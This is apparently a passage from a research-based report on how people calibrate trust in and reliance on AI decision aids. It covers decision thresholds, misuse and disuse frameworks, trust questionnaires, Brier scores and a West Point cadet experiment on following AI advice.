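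Users of fixed-rule aids can often recognise the conditions in which the aid is unreliable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) gives the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can go wrong in snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers recognise such scenes and override it. A learned aid may fail in conditions with no such visible sign.

### When one error costs more than another

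A wrong strike is a far more serious error than a wrong label in an archive. Let *G* be the gain from striking a military vehicle, *L* the loss from striking a civilian one, and *M* the loss from leaving a military vehicle alone. If the probability that the vehicle is military is *p*, the expected value of striking is *pG* − (1 − *p*)*L*, and the expected value of holding fire is −*pM*. Striking is better when *p* is greater than *L* / (*L* + *G* + *M*).

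If a wrong strike counts nine times as heavily as the gain from a right one, and holding fire does no harm, the threshold is 9/10, so a "military" label must be right more than 90% of the time before anyone acts on it. If the vehicle may be about to fire on friendly troops, and the harm from leaving a military vehicle alone counts five times as heavily as the gain from a right strike, the threshold drops to 9/15, or 60%.

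Scarcity can also set the threshold. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), a paper on algorithms in courts, hospitals and housing offices, notes that institutions choose cut-offs to fit their budgets as well as to balance errors that differ in seriousness. A crew with two missiles left might reasonably wait for a more certain target than the consequences of error alone would require.

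Accurate trust therefore doesn't settle whether to rely on an aid. Suppose the analyst's 88% holds for "military" labels as well as labels in general. He should follow the aid when he sorts images for an archive, because 88% is better than 80%. He shouldn't strike on its label alone at a threshold of 90%, but he could at a threshold of 60%. He has the same accurate trust in the aid in all three cases.

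The probability in this rule is the chance that a vehicle the aid flags is military. On the road with 2% military traffic, that chance was only 28%, even in clear weather. In clear weather, it exceeds 90% only when about a third or more of the vehicles are military.

A second opinion can also help when it is less accurate than the aid, if striking a civilian vehicle is much worse than missing a military one. Suppose half the vehicles are military and the aid flags 100 in clear view, 95 of them correctly. Striking all of them gains 95 and loses 5 × 9 = 45, for a net 50. Suppose instead that the crew strikes only when the analyst agrees, and that his errors are independent of the aid's. He agrees with 76 of the correct flags and one of the wrong ones, so the net rises to 76 − 9 = 67. The result improves because his check prevents four of the five strikes on civilian vehicles.

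If the five civilian vehicles that misled the aid also mislead the analyst, requiring the two to agree gives 76 correct strikes and five wrong ones, a net 31, which is worse than not asking him. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) covers the reverse case, in which a person receives a machine's advice. In its model, the advice never makes an ideal user do worse, and it helps less the more it overlaps with what the user already knows. But an ideal user knows exactly how their own errors overlap with the machine's, and crews seldom do.

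### The cost of effort, and whose costs count

Looking closely at a snowy image takes time and attention. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, add this cost to the comparison. In their model, a person earns a reward *γ* for a correct answer, pays a penalty *β* for a wrong one, and spends effort worth *λ* if he works the answer out himself. A rational person accepts the AI's answer when

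*P*(AI right) ≥ *P*(person right) − *λ* / (*γ* + *β*).

In snow, the aid is right 60% of the time and the analyst 80%, so he will accept its label if the last term is at least 0.2. If he gains one point for a right answer and loses one for a wrong answer, the term reaches 0.2 when he would give up 0.4 points to avoid looking for himself. He then follows the aid even though he knows it is less accurate than he is, because the extra accuracy isn't worth the effort to him.

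Whether this is misuse depends on whose interests the assessor considers. The analyst has chosen well for himself, but the army and anyone near the vehicle would have preferred him to look. A military assessor should generally weigh the consequences for the mission and for the people a strike could harm, and count the analyst's effort only when he could use the time for something else, such as watching a second screen.

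Holstein and colleagues had 180 people classify distorted photographs with an AI's help. Some received a bonus for correct answers they had worked out themselves, but only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low. This group over-relied on the AI less often, and their results improved. Others could earn a bonus on any picture, and some pursued it at the expense of accuracy. People's reliance can therefore change with the rewards even when the AI and the information about it stay the same.

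### Perceived utility

Dzindolet and colleagues built their framework for the US Army to explain why operators often don't follow these rules. They argue that an aid's reliability means little to an operator until he compares how reliable he thinks the aid is with how reliable he thinks he is. They call the result of this comparison the aid's *perceived utility*.

An analyst can judge the aid correctly and still rely on it too much or too little if he misjudges his own accuracy. If he rightly believes the aid is right 88% of the time but thinks he is right 92% of the time, he will ignore it on images where he should follow it. Improving the aid from 88% to 91% wouldn't change his mind. An assessor who asks only about his trust in the aid would miss this error.

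Dzindolet and colleagues expect people to overrate both their own performance and that of machines they haven't used. Before one of the photograph experiments, students predicted that the detector would make about 14 errors in 200 pictures and that another student would make about 46. The two tendencies have opposite effects on reliance, so the framework alone isn't enough to predict whether a new crew will rely on the aid too much or too little.

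*Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce, 2002) distinguishes *appraisal errors*, in which the operator misjudges which option is better, from *action errors*, in which the operator knows which is better but chooses the other. More accurate trust can correct only appraisal errors. Some students in the photograph experiments seem to have had other reasons for choosing their own answers. One wrote that any reward should depend on how well he or she had done. About 17% of those paired with a machine gave reasons of this kind, compared with 44% of those paired with another person.

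The framework also includes motivation. People put in less effort when they think their contribution isn't needed, the team's success won't affect the outcome, or the work is more trouble than it is worth. Fatigue, boredom and other tasks make the work more burdensome and so encourage reliance on the aid, while severe penalties for failure discourage it. Dzindolet and colleagues therefore conclude that disuse may be a bigger problem than misuse in combat, and they cite interviews in which some Gulf War soldiers said they had turned their automated systems off.

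Holstein and colleagues' formula is partly consistent with Dzindolet and colleagues' forecast for combat, because its effort term shrinks as the stakes grow. But in the formula, high stakes bring a rational person back to the correct level of reliance, whereas Dzindolet and colleagues think that soldiers may rely on the aid too little and reject good advice. The forecast is doubtful even within their own framework, because battle raises the penalties for failure but also makes crews tired and busy, which should make them rely on the aid more. A few interviews can't show which effect is stronger.

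### Separating too much reliance from poor choices

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to measure how far a real person falls short of the standard. It defines the *reliance level* as how often a person takes the AI's answer when it differs from his own. It leaves out cases where the two answers agree, because nobody can tell whose answer he took.

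They then calculate two scores for an ideal decision-maker. The *rational baseline* is the higher of the scores from always following the AI and never following it, which is 825 for the imaginary aid. The *rational benchmark* is the best score for someone who uses all the available information and picks one of the two answers each time. For an analyst who can recognise only snow, this is 865. The difference of 40 is the most he and the aid can gain from working together.

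If the analyst's errors are independent of the aid's within each condition, the two will disagree on 305 of the 1,000 images. The aid will be right on 165 of these and the analyst on 140. The best policy is to follow the aid on the 217 disagreements over images without snow, so the appropriate reliance level is 217/305, or 71%.

Suppose a second analyst with the same eyesight also follows the aid in 71% of disagreements, but picks them at random, regardless of snow. He gets about 818 labels right, more than he would alone but fewer than the aid would alone, which suggests that he relies on it too little. But he has accepted about 100 wrong labels and rejected only about 48 right ones, which suggests that he relies on it too much. Guo and colleagues point out that published experiments have run into this contradiction. The second analyst follows the aid exactly as often as he should, but on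 the wrong images.

To separate the two faults, Guo and colleagues calculate a third score, the best anyone could achieve at the person's reliance level. The gap between the benchmark and this score is the *reliance loss*, and the gap between this score and the person's own is the *discrimination loss*. (They divide both by the possible gain from working together, here 40, to make results from different experiments comparable.) The second analyst has no reliance loss and a discrimination loss of 47 labels. A third analyst, who accepts every label, scores 825, and his shortfall of 40 is all reliance loss.

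The method can mislead in extreme cases like the third analyst's. Someone who always follows the aid never has to choose between images, so his discrimination loss is zero by definition. But he may follow it every time because he doesn't realise that snow matters. An assessor should ask him why he always follows the aid before deciding what to teach him. Guo and colleagues accept that a remedy for one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

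Guo and colleagues applied the method to three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered multiple-choice questions from a law school entrance test with an AI about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that the AI's explanations had made people rely on it too much. Guo and colleagues found that people did rely on it too much, but that this hurt their performance only a little. Most of the loss in performance came from accepting the AI's answers on the wrong questions. Teaching these people about the AI's overall accuracy would have done little, because they needed help telling its good answers from its bad ones.

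In an experiment by Lai and Tan, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better at this than they were that even an ideal decision-maker would have gained very little by combining their judgement with the AI's. Anyone planning a similar trial with soldiers should first calculate the possible gain, because if there is none, even a perfect crew can't show that it adds anything to the aid.

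The third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues, asked people to predict whether defendants would be rearrested. Those who answered before seeing the AI's prediction had a lower reliance loss but a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first brought them closer to the right amount of reliance without helping them choose when to rely.

All these results depend on how the researchers estimate the ideal score. When every case is different, as with texts, treating the experiment's data as if they covered every possible case lets the ideal decision-maker know each answer in advance. This raises the benchmark and makes people look worse at discriminating than they are. Guo and colleagues used this method for their main results, but report that their conclusions held when they grouped similar cases together.

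### Is misuse only a label given in hindsight?

A fair criticism of some definitions is that they let people identify misuse only after reliance has ended badly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments that measured appropriate reliance on AI and describes a common definition under which people should accept the AI's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is not. People can't apply that definition when deciding whether to rely on the advice unless they already know whether it is correct.

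Fok and Weld call this *outcome-graded* reliance and argue that it leads to absurd judgments. By this standard, a patient who goes to the best doctor and has an unlucky result chose wrongly. If a bank's AI gives the same advice on two identical loan applications and only one borrower repays, following the advice was right for one loan and wrong for the other. They propose *strategy-graded* reliance instead, which is appropriate if the person accepts the AI's advice when he can expect the AI to do better than he would.

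Suppose half the vehicles on a road are military, the view is clear, and the aid flags a truck as military. The analyst checks the truck himself and agrees. If his errors and the aid's are independent, the chance that the truck is military is nearly 99%, well above the 90% threshold, so the crew strikes. The truck turns out to be civilian. The outcome is terrible, but relying on the aid was right by the standard the crew had. About one in 77 such strikes will hit a civilian vehicle, and a commander who finds that rate unacceptable should have set a higher threshold beforehand.

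Grading by outcome would also count against an analyst who follows the best policy available to him and gets 865 labels right. He accepts 95 wrong labels from the aid, 35 on vehicles in clear view and 60 on camouflaged ones, and rejects about 24 right labels in snow. An investigator who reviewed his errors one by one would find nearly 120 apparent cases of misuse or disuse, even though he made no avoidable mistake.

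The objection fails against strategy-graded reliance, but hindsight can still distort the judgment if it draws on information the person didn't have. According to Fok and Weld, a person might base his expectation on the AI's past record, the details of the case, the AI's advice itself, or its explanation. After a strike on a vehicle in the new camouflage, an investigator holding the makers' table could say that the analyst should have noticed the paint. Following the aid was wrong given the table, but right given what the analyst could see. If nobody had told him about the pattern, he didn't misuse the aid, and the investigator should ask who had the table and why it never reached him.

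An assessor can avoid hindsight bias by writing down before an exercise which cues the crew can see, how accurate the aid and the crew each are when those cues are present, and what threshold the commander has set. The assessor can then judge each decision against that list without knowing the outcome.

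## Measuring trust and reliance, and scoring the match

An assessor has to find out how much the crew trusts the aid, as well as how often the aid is right and when the crew should follow it. Researchers give people questionnaires, ask them how likely the aid is to be right, or watch what they do with its advice. These methods measure different things, and their results often disagree.

### Questionnaires

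Questionnaires are the most common way to measure trust. Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2024), in *To Trust or Distrust AI*, cite an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them. The most popular questionnaire is a scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000 for automated systems in general. People rate twelve statements, such as "the system is dependable", from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). Seven statements express trust and five express distrust.

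Jian and colleagues found that people who rated trust high rated distrust low, so they treated the two as opposite ends of one scale. Many researchers therefore reverse the five distrust ratings and average them with the seven trust ratings. Scharowski and colleagues tested this practice by showing 1,485 people two videos each, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. The AI did well in one video and failed in the other. A single score fitted the ratings badly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, although one measure of fit still missed the researchers' target. The participants only watched the AI, so people who depend on a system might answer differently.

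The difference matters because a crew can trust an aid and be wary of it at the same time. A gunner who rates all twelve statements 6 averages 4.3 once the distrust ratings are reversed, and one who has no opinion and rates everything 4 averages 4.0. Their single scores are almost the same, though the first gunner may have good reasons for both his trust and his distrust.

The scale has other weaknesses. Reviewers for the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires used in research on people and robots, note that the scale's developers tested single words but published whole statements, and did not report how they turned the words into statements. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'?* (Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, 2019) found that the scale skews towards positive ratings. It may also fail to separate aids of different quality. In *Effects of Probabilistic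 Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, an experiment on decisions about dangerous weather in flight, average trust was 4.02 with basic support from the tool, 4.57 with moderate support and 4.58 with high support. People may have trusted the two better versions equally, or the scale may have missed a difference.

Researchers often reword a validated scale's statements to suit their own system, which can undermine the scale's validity. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications do this, and they themselves replaced "system" with "AI".

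Chancey and colleagues published a different scale in 2017, with separate scores for performance, process and purpose, the kinds of information that Lee and See think trust is based on. The separate scores can show, for instance, that a crew believes in the aid's record but has no idea how the aid works. Chancey's scale and Jian's were only weakly related among 129 students who had worked with imperfect alarms in flight simulators, and Jian's distrust ratings predicted none of Chancey's three scores. In one of the experiments, students with three tasks reported more trust on Jian's scale than students with two, but the groups did not differ on Chancey's. An army that wants to compare two units therefore has to give both the same scale.

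Chancey's scale is better for finding out why a crew trusts an aid, and Jian's for finding out whether the crew is actively suspicious of it. An assessor can't compare either score directly with the aid's reliability, because nobody knows whether a 5 out of 7 is too high for an aid that is right 82.5% of the time.

### Stated probabilities

An assessor can avoid this problem by asking the crew, for each condition and kind of label, how many labels in 100 it expects to be right. But this measures an expectation, which is only part of trust as Lee and See define it. A crew can correctly expect 88 labels in 100 to be right and still feel too uneasy to act on them. Many people are also unused to stating probabilities and give round numbers such as 50 or 90.

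Trust ratings depend on when people are asked. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that most earlier studies measured trust only once, at the end. In its experiment, 75 people did 40 memory trials with an aid's help and rated their trust after each trial. The aid's failures changed their ratings more than its successes did. If a crew has worked in both sun and snow, a single rating at the end of the day will blend its trust in the two conditions, with extra weight on whatever went wrong.

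People's trust ratings don't always follow an aid's reliability, even when researchers ask for them often. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, people rated their trust from 0 to 100 over several blocks of trials. The ratings didn't differ between the group whose aid was improving and the group whose aid was getting worse, and they didn't change from block to block. In *An Investigation of Drivers' Dynamic Situational Trust in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), by contrast, participants quickly adjusted their ratings to self-driving cars that were right 95%, 85% or 70% of the time, although nobody had told them these figures.

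Some researchers score a user's trust as either calibrated or miscalibrated. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), a study of people using language models as daily assistants, does this by comparing a user's belief that a task will turn out correctly with whether it does. This score is easy to understand, but it doesn't distinguish a user who was barely confident from one who was certain.

### What people do with the advice

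To observe behaviour, researchers often have a person answer alone, see the aid's advice, and then give a final answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) describes this method, the judge-advisor paradigm, as widely used, and lists agreement with the AI and final-answer accuracy among the usual measures.

Agreement alone is a poor measure of reliance. An analyst who is right 80% of the time and an aid that is right 95% of the time, with independent errors, will agree on about 77% of clear images even if the analyst never looks at the aid's labels. The *switch rate* is more informative. It is how often people who answer first change to the aid's answer when it differs from theirs, and it is Guo and colleagues' reliance level for those people.

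A busy analyst may still switch without trusting the aid. Yu, Zhou and colleagues concluded from an experiment with aids of varying accuracy that trust can be inferred from a series of decisions but not from a single decision.

In the driving study, people's own ratings reflected the car's accuracy well, but their agreement and switching barely did. This challenges the assumption, which researchers sometimes make, that behaviour is the more objective measure. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) notes that ratings and behaviour can diverge, and uses both. It asks people whether they would trust the system to make similar judgments and has them flag errors in its reasoning.

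How closely a trust questionnaire agrees with a measure of calibration can depend on how the aid communicates. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* scores calibration with *d′*, a statistic from signal detection theory that measures how well people distinguish two kinds of case. Across all participants, *d′* correlated at 0.36 with a trust questionnaire. The correlation was 0.57 among those whose aid communicated meaningfully and zero among those whose aid made meaningless remarks. An assessor may therefore learn nothing about a crew's calibration from a questionnaire that worked well with a different aid.

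### Acting on alarms and trusting silence

Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, separates two behaviours that most measures combine. *Compliance* is acting when an aid gives an alarm. *Reliance*, in his narrower sense, is taking no action when the aid is silent. For example, a guard complies with an alarm by running to the fence whenever it sounds, and relies on it by reading a book while it is silent.

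On the imaginary road where 2% of vehicles are military, most clear-weather flags are wrong but almost every silence is right. A crew should therefore check the flags and can usually leave the other vehicles alone. A crew that rejected all 680 flags and accepted all 9,320 silences would agree with the aid 93% of the time. An assessor who saw only that figure would think the crew trusted the aid almost completely.

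False alarms and misses also affect people differently. *A Process Model of Trust in Automation* (Zuniga, McCurry and Trafton, 2014) summarises an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and McCarley in which an aid prone to false alarms reduced both compliance and reliance, as Meyer defines them, whereas an aid prone to misses reduced only reliance. The paper itself swaps the two terms, using "reliance" for agreeing that a tumour is present and "compliance" for agreeing that there is none. Anyone comparing studies has to check how each one defines the two terms.

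Zuniga and colleagues ran an experiment at the US Naval Research Laboratory with 60 students, who steered a simulated drill and had to open another window to see whether a cart was full. An imperfect alarm sounded when it detected a full cart. Its four versions were equally good at telling full carts from empty ones, but the one that sounded least readily caught 67% of full carts with 3% false alarms, and the one that sounded most readily caught 91% with 15%. The students responded to about 97% of alarms whichever version they had. The researchers think this was because checking the cart took so little effort. The groups were small, so the experiment could have missed a modest difference, but the explanation is plausible. High compliance is therefore weak evidence of a crew's trust when the crew loses nothing by checking a flag.

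Silence is harder to interpret when the aid has learned from data. An engine alarm with a fixed threshold stays quiet because the temperature is below the threshold or the sensor has failed. A learned detector may also stay quiet because a vehicle looks unlike anything in its training images. An assessor needs to test how the crew responds to silence as well as to flags, which requires someone to find the vehicles the aid missed.

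### Right and wrong advice, followed and rejected

An assessor who knows what each vehicle was can sort every decision into one of four outcomes. Suppose the analyst, who is right 80% of the time when working alone, labels the makers' images in clear view and in snow. These counts of his final answers are invented.

| Condition | Right label followed | Right label rejected | Wrong label followed | Wrong label rejected |
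|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear view (700) | 632 | 33 | 28 | 7 |
| Snow (200) | 108 | 12 | 48 | 32 |

People often call the third column misuse and the second disuse, but the rate depends on the denominator. If the assessor divides the number of wrong labels the analyst followed by all trials, the misuse rate is 4% in clear view and 24% in snow, so the analyst seems six times as gullible in snow. If the assessor divides by only the trials on which the aid was wrong, the rate is 80% (28 of 35) in clear view and 60% (48 of 80) in snow, so the analyst seems more gullible in clear view.

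The share of all trials in which the analyst follows a wrong label equals the aid's error rate multiplied by his rate of following wrong labels. That is 5% of 80%, or 4%, in clear view, and 40% of 60%, or 24%, in snow. A commander needs this figure to know how often the crew will act on a bad label. It is a bad measure of the analyst, though, because a better aid would lower it even if he behaved as before. To judge him, evaluators should divide by the number of trials with wrong labels, which can be scarce. With only 35 wrong labels in clear view, the 80% has a margin of about 13 points either way, and 100 clear images would supply only about five wrong labels.

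Both rates are based on outcomes, so neither measures misuse in the strict sense. His answers before seeing the labels are more informative. Suppose he and the aid disagreed on 161 clear images, and he switched to its label on 121 of them, while they disagreed on 88 snowy images, and he switched on 44. Judged by what he could expect from the aid, he disused it on 40 clear images and misused it on 44 snowy ones, including 12 where its label happened to be right. Both faults are hard to see in the four-outcome table because it also counts the labels he would have agreed with anyway.

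The table also doesn't show whether people checked a recommendation before accepting it. A gunner who accepts a label after a careful look and one who accepts it at once both appear under "followed", though only the second has let the aid decide. Beth Hartzler, a researcher at the defence contractor CAE USA, recorded whether people complied with a recommendation, verified it or rejected it.

### A single score for stated trust

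When a crew states the probability that each label is right, an assessor can score how well those probabilities match what happened. The *Brier score*, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, is the mean squared difference between the stated probabilities and the outcomes, with a right label counted as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A lower score is better.

Suppose a crew puts the chance that the label is right at 82.5% for each of the makers' 1,000 images. Its squared error is (1 − 0.825)², or about 0.031, on each of the 825 right labels and 0.825², or about 0.681, on each of the 175 wrong ones. The average is 0.144. The crew is perfectly calibrated on average, since it expects 825 right labels and gets 825, but its trust doesn't help it decide which labels to follow.

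Another crew says 95% in clear view, 60% in snow and 40% for the new camouflage. Its score is

0.7 × 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.60 × 0.40 + 0.1 × 0.40 × 0.60 = 0.105.

Forecasters explain the difference by splitting the score into parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty.

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between each stated probability and how often the labels given that probability were right. Uncertainty depends only on the aid's overall accuracy, here 0.825 × 0.175 = 0.144. Resolution is the average squared gap between the accuracy of the labels given each probability and the overall accuracy. Miscalibration is zero for both crews. Resolution is zero for the crew that always says 82.5% and 0.039 for the other.

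Lee and See use *resolution* differently from forecasters. They mean how much trust changes when capability changes, while forecasters mean how well the stated probabilities sort cases with different success rates, whatever the probabilities are. A crew that says 84% in clear view, 80% in snow and 78% for camouflage has sorted the images perfectly, so its forecasting resolution is the full 0.039. Its resolution is poor in Lee and See's sense, because its trust changes by only 6 points while the aid's accuracy changes by 55. In the Brier score, that fault appears as miscalibration, and the score rises to 0.136. The crew could keep the same forecasting resolution even if it trusted the aid most in the worst condition.

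An assessor has to compare a crew's score with the best score that crew could achieve. A crew that can recognise snow but not the new camouflage can at best say 88% without snow and 60% with it, which scores 0.132 rather than 0.105. The score also depends on the mix of conditions. In the snowy January mix, where 70% of vehicles appear in snow, even trust that matches every condition scores 0.20, so an assessor can't use raw scores to compare a winter crew with a summer one.

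With some fixed-rule aids, a crew could score close to zero, because someone who knows the rule and the situation can often tell whether the aid will be right. With a learned aid, nobody can say which 35 of the 700 clear-view labels will be wrong, so a crew that knows the table perfectly would still score 0.105.

Trust researchers mostly use rougher methods. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) found that the most common was to check whether people trust a reliable system more than an unreliable one. A crew that expected 99% in clear view and 95% in snow would pass, though it overtrusts the aid in both. Other researchers compare behaviour with an ideal. Jensen and colleagues let people search pictures for dangerous vehicles themselves or delegate pictures to an aid, and could then define delegating 18 pictures as too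 much trust and 10 as too little. But people may also delegate to save themselves work. *Quantifying Calibration* (Goroza, McCarthy-Bui and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring trust, reliance and capability on scales with a true zero, so researchers can compare them directly.

*Trust in automated vehicles*, a review of research on drivers, argues instead that assessing the balance between trust and capability explains more about why people use automation than measuring that balance objectively does. One of its examples is a driver who gets ready to take the wheel because he expects the car to ask him to. An observer can reasonably call that well-calibrated trust without any numbers, but still has to know what the car was about to do, so the judgment depends on the same comparison. This approach is sensible when an exercise is too short for counting, and it can show an assessor why a score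 was bad.

### Whether well-calibrated users perform better

Most of this effort assumes that people whose trust matches an aid's reliability make better use of it. Merritt, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?*, tested that assumption with 155 students who screened X-ray images of luggage with help from a fictitious automated screener, whose reliability the researchers varied during the task.

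The researchers measured calibration in three ways. *Perceptual accuracy* is how close a person's estimate of the aid's reliability is to its true reliability at a given time. *Perceptual sensitivity* is how much that estimate changes as the true reliability changes. *Trust sensitivity* is how much the person's trust changes as the true reliability changes. Students who noticed how the aid's accuracy was changing did better on all three measures.

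Only perceptual accuracy was related to how well the students did the task and how often they caught the aid's failures. Together, the measures explained 9% of the variance in performance and 4% in catching failures, which is very little for something researchers treat as central.

One reason may be that trust can be sensitive to changes in reliability without matching it well. Merritt and colleagues point out that people with very sensitive trust might overreact. If the imaginary aid's reliability fell from 95% to 60% and a crew's trust fell from 95% to 20%, their trust would be highly sensitive but far too low. A trainee who is right 55% of the time would then reject an aid that is still more accurate than he is.

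A screener who accurately estimates the aid's overall reliability still doesn't know which bags it has got wrong, just as a constant 82.5% doesn't help the imaginary crew. The students' skill at screening bags unaided, and their confidence in that skill, presumably mattered too. The experiment used one task and students with little at stake, so it doesn't prove that calibration is unimportant. Even so, it means that an assessor shouldn't take a good calibration score as proof that a crew makes good decisions, and should measure the decisions as well.

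### Signs of a bad measurement

A trust questionnaire can't show whether trust is calibrated without a record of the aid's reliability. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* (Rehman, 2026) surveyed 342 people in South Korea about an AI system each had chosen. It measured "trust calibration" by asking whether their trust matched the system's performance. People who trusted their system more also tended to think their trust was better calibrated, but an overconfident user would think so too. Rehman had no data on how well the systems worked, and acknowledges that the results can't show whether anyone's trust was actually calibrated. An army that reports only that trust in an aid rose after an exercise has the same gap in its evidence.

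A reliability figure measured under different conditions is hardly better. If the only available figure is the makers' 82.5% and the exercise takes place in snow, a crew that correctly expects 60% will look distrustful.

An assessor should also ask where the aid's errors came from. With a fixed-rule aid, a tester can often produce a realistic failure by setting up a situation the rules don't cover. Testers can't make a learned aid fail on demand, so they often insert false labels at random. Many of these labels are obviously wrong, such as "bus" on a clear picture of a tank. Real errors are probably more common on pictures that people also find hard, so a crew that rejects most of the inserted errors may still accept most of the real ones.

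Another concern is that much of the evidence comes from students and paid online volunteers. The US project CaTE has tried to collect data from soldiers. According to *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, the project held six data-collection events, mostly with infantrymen, one of which was a tabletop wargame with 13 participants. The researchers were still collecting and analysing the data when that account appeared.

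## Telling misuse from disuse in soldiers' use of AI advice

A few recent experiments have tested soldiers or officer cadets instead of students and paid volunteers, and their results seem to conflict. American cadets followed an AI's wrong advice less often than civilians did. Israeli personnel approved strikes less readily when the information came from an AI than from human officers. Australian cadets shot or held fire much as they would have without an AI's labels. An assessor needs to know how often the aid was right and what people would have answered without it to decide whether any of these groups misused or disused it.

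### The West Point experiment

In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 members of the public who had done the same task in 2022. To match the cadets, the researchers included only members of the public aged 25 or under who had been to university. The task and the public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's 2024 study of 9,000 adults in the United States, Britain, France, Sweden, Australia, Japan, South Korea, China and Russia.

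Each participant had to decide whether ten aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an adversary's. They judged by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They first practised on five aircraft with no time limit, and learned after each whether they were right. In the test, they had seven or ten seconds, and the researchers hid some of the features partly or completely.

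After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could keep or change their answer. The recommendation came from an AI or a human analyst, described either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing and training. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right. In about one round in nine, participants received no recommendation and moved on.

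Kahn and colleagues counted errors only in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Wrong advice followed | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Right advice rejected | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
| Modelled chance of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public did, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. They rejected correct advice about as often as the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that cadets are less prone to automation bias, but that whatever protects them from it does not make them more likely to accept correct advice.

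### What the percentages are percentages of

The 3.9% and 9.0% are shares of all trials with AI advice, whether right or wrong. The advice was wrong in about half of them, so even a cadet who followed every wrong recommendation would have scored only about 50%.

The modelled rates cover only trials in which the advice was wrong. They come from a regression on 870 such trials from both groups, adjusted for age, sex, practice accuracy, AI background and trust in AI. They are about twice the raw percentages because their denominators are about half as large. The 95% interval is 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets and 15.0% to 21.3% for the public.

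An assessor applying the result to another aid should start from the modelled rate, because the 3.9% depends on an artificial mix of right and wrong advice. If a crew followed 8.3% of the imaginary aid's wrong labels, it would follow a wrong label on 0.4% of vehicles in clear view and 3.3% of those in snow.

The figures for correct advice are harder to interpret because Kahn and colleagues count people as following advice only if they changed their answer to match it. A cadet who had already identified an aircraft correctly and kept his answer after receiving correct advice therefore appears to count as having rejected the advice.

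The totals support this reading. If the advice was right in half of the cadets' 516 trials, they "rejected" right advice in 229 of about 258 trials, or nearly 90%. But they had answered correctly 77% of the time during practice, so they must often have had the right answer before they saw the advice. If their first answers in the easier rounds were also right 77% of the time, right advice differed from those answers in only about 59 trials. Even if they had refused to switch in all 59, real refusals would make up 11% of all trials, compared with the 44% counted as rejections.

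The public were right only 52% of the time in the practice rounds. On the same assumptions, right advice contradicted them in up to 382 trials, or 24% of all trials. These estimates are rough because the timed rounds differed from practice, but they show that there could be a real difference between the groups even though their percentages are nearly equal. They also undermine the paper's finding that people rejected right advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

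Even a real refusal would not strictly have been disuse, because the AI was right about half the time on a choice between two answers, no better than a coin toss. A cadet who was right 77% of the time would have done best never to follow its advice without checking it.

The cadets did not know how accurate the AI was. They knew only whether the researchers had described the adviser as well tested, and they switched more often when it was (8.5% of the time, against 4.6% for advisers still in testing). The matched public barely distinguished between the two, at 11.7% and 11.4%. (The paper's summary table gives higher overall rates of switching, 14% for cadets and 23% for the public, so the contrast between the groups is safer to use than the levels.)

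Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. The response was sensible given how the aid had been described to the cadets, but that description was unrelated to how often the advice was right. The cadets matched their trust to a claim about the aid's capability, and would presumably do the same with a manufacturer's false claim.

### Why the cadets may have differed from the public

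The cadets' greater skill at the task is one possible explanation. Somebody who can't tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice from a source described as well trained. A difference between the groups remains after the regression adjusts for practice accuracy, but five practice pictures are a crude measure of skill. A person who is right 77% of the time in the long run will get three or fewer out of five about a third of the time. Adjusting for this score probably removes only part of the effect of skill.

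The three years between the surveys also matter because ChatGPT and similar programs became widely known in that time. Kahn and colleagues reply that recognising aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and that the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. The first point is sound, but people's willingness to accept an AI's advice could have changed even if their ability to recognise aircraft did not.

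The cadets were also more likely than the public sample to be men (about 72% compared with 43%) and to have studied science or engineering. All the cadets were training for one country's army, while the public sample came from nine countries. Of the 529 cadets invited, 45% completed the survey, in return for a bonus worth 0.1% of the points in a course.

The experiment did not vary training, so it can't support press coverage that attributed the result to training, such as Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026). Cadets learn about AI at West Point, and 14% of them answered both of the survey's quiz questions on it correctly, compared with about 0.3% (25 of 9,000) in the original study. But in the regression, people's AI background did not detectably predict whether they followed wrong advice. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets'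 training is "probably not representative of the average military right now".

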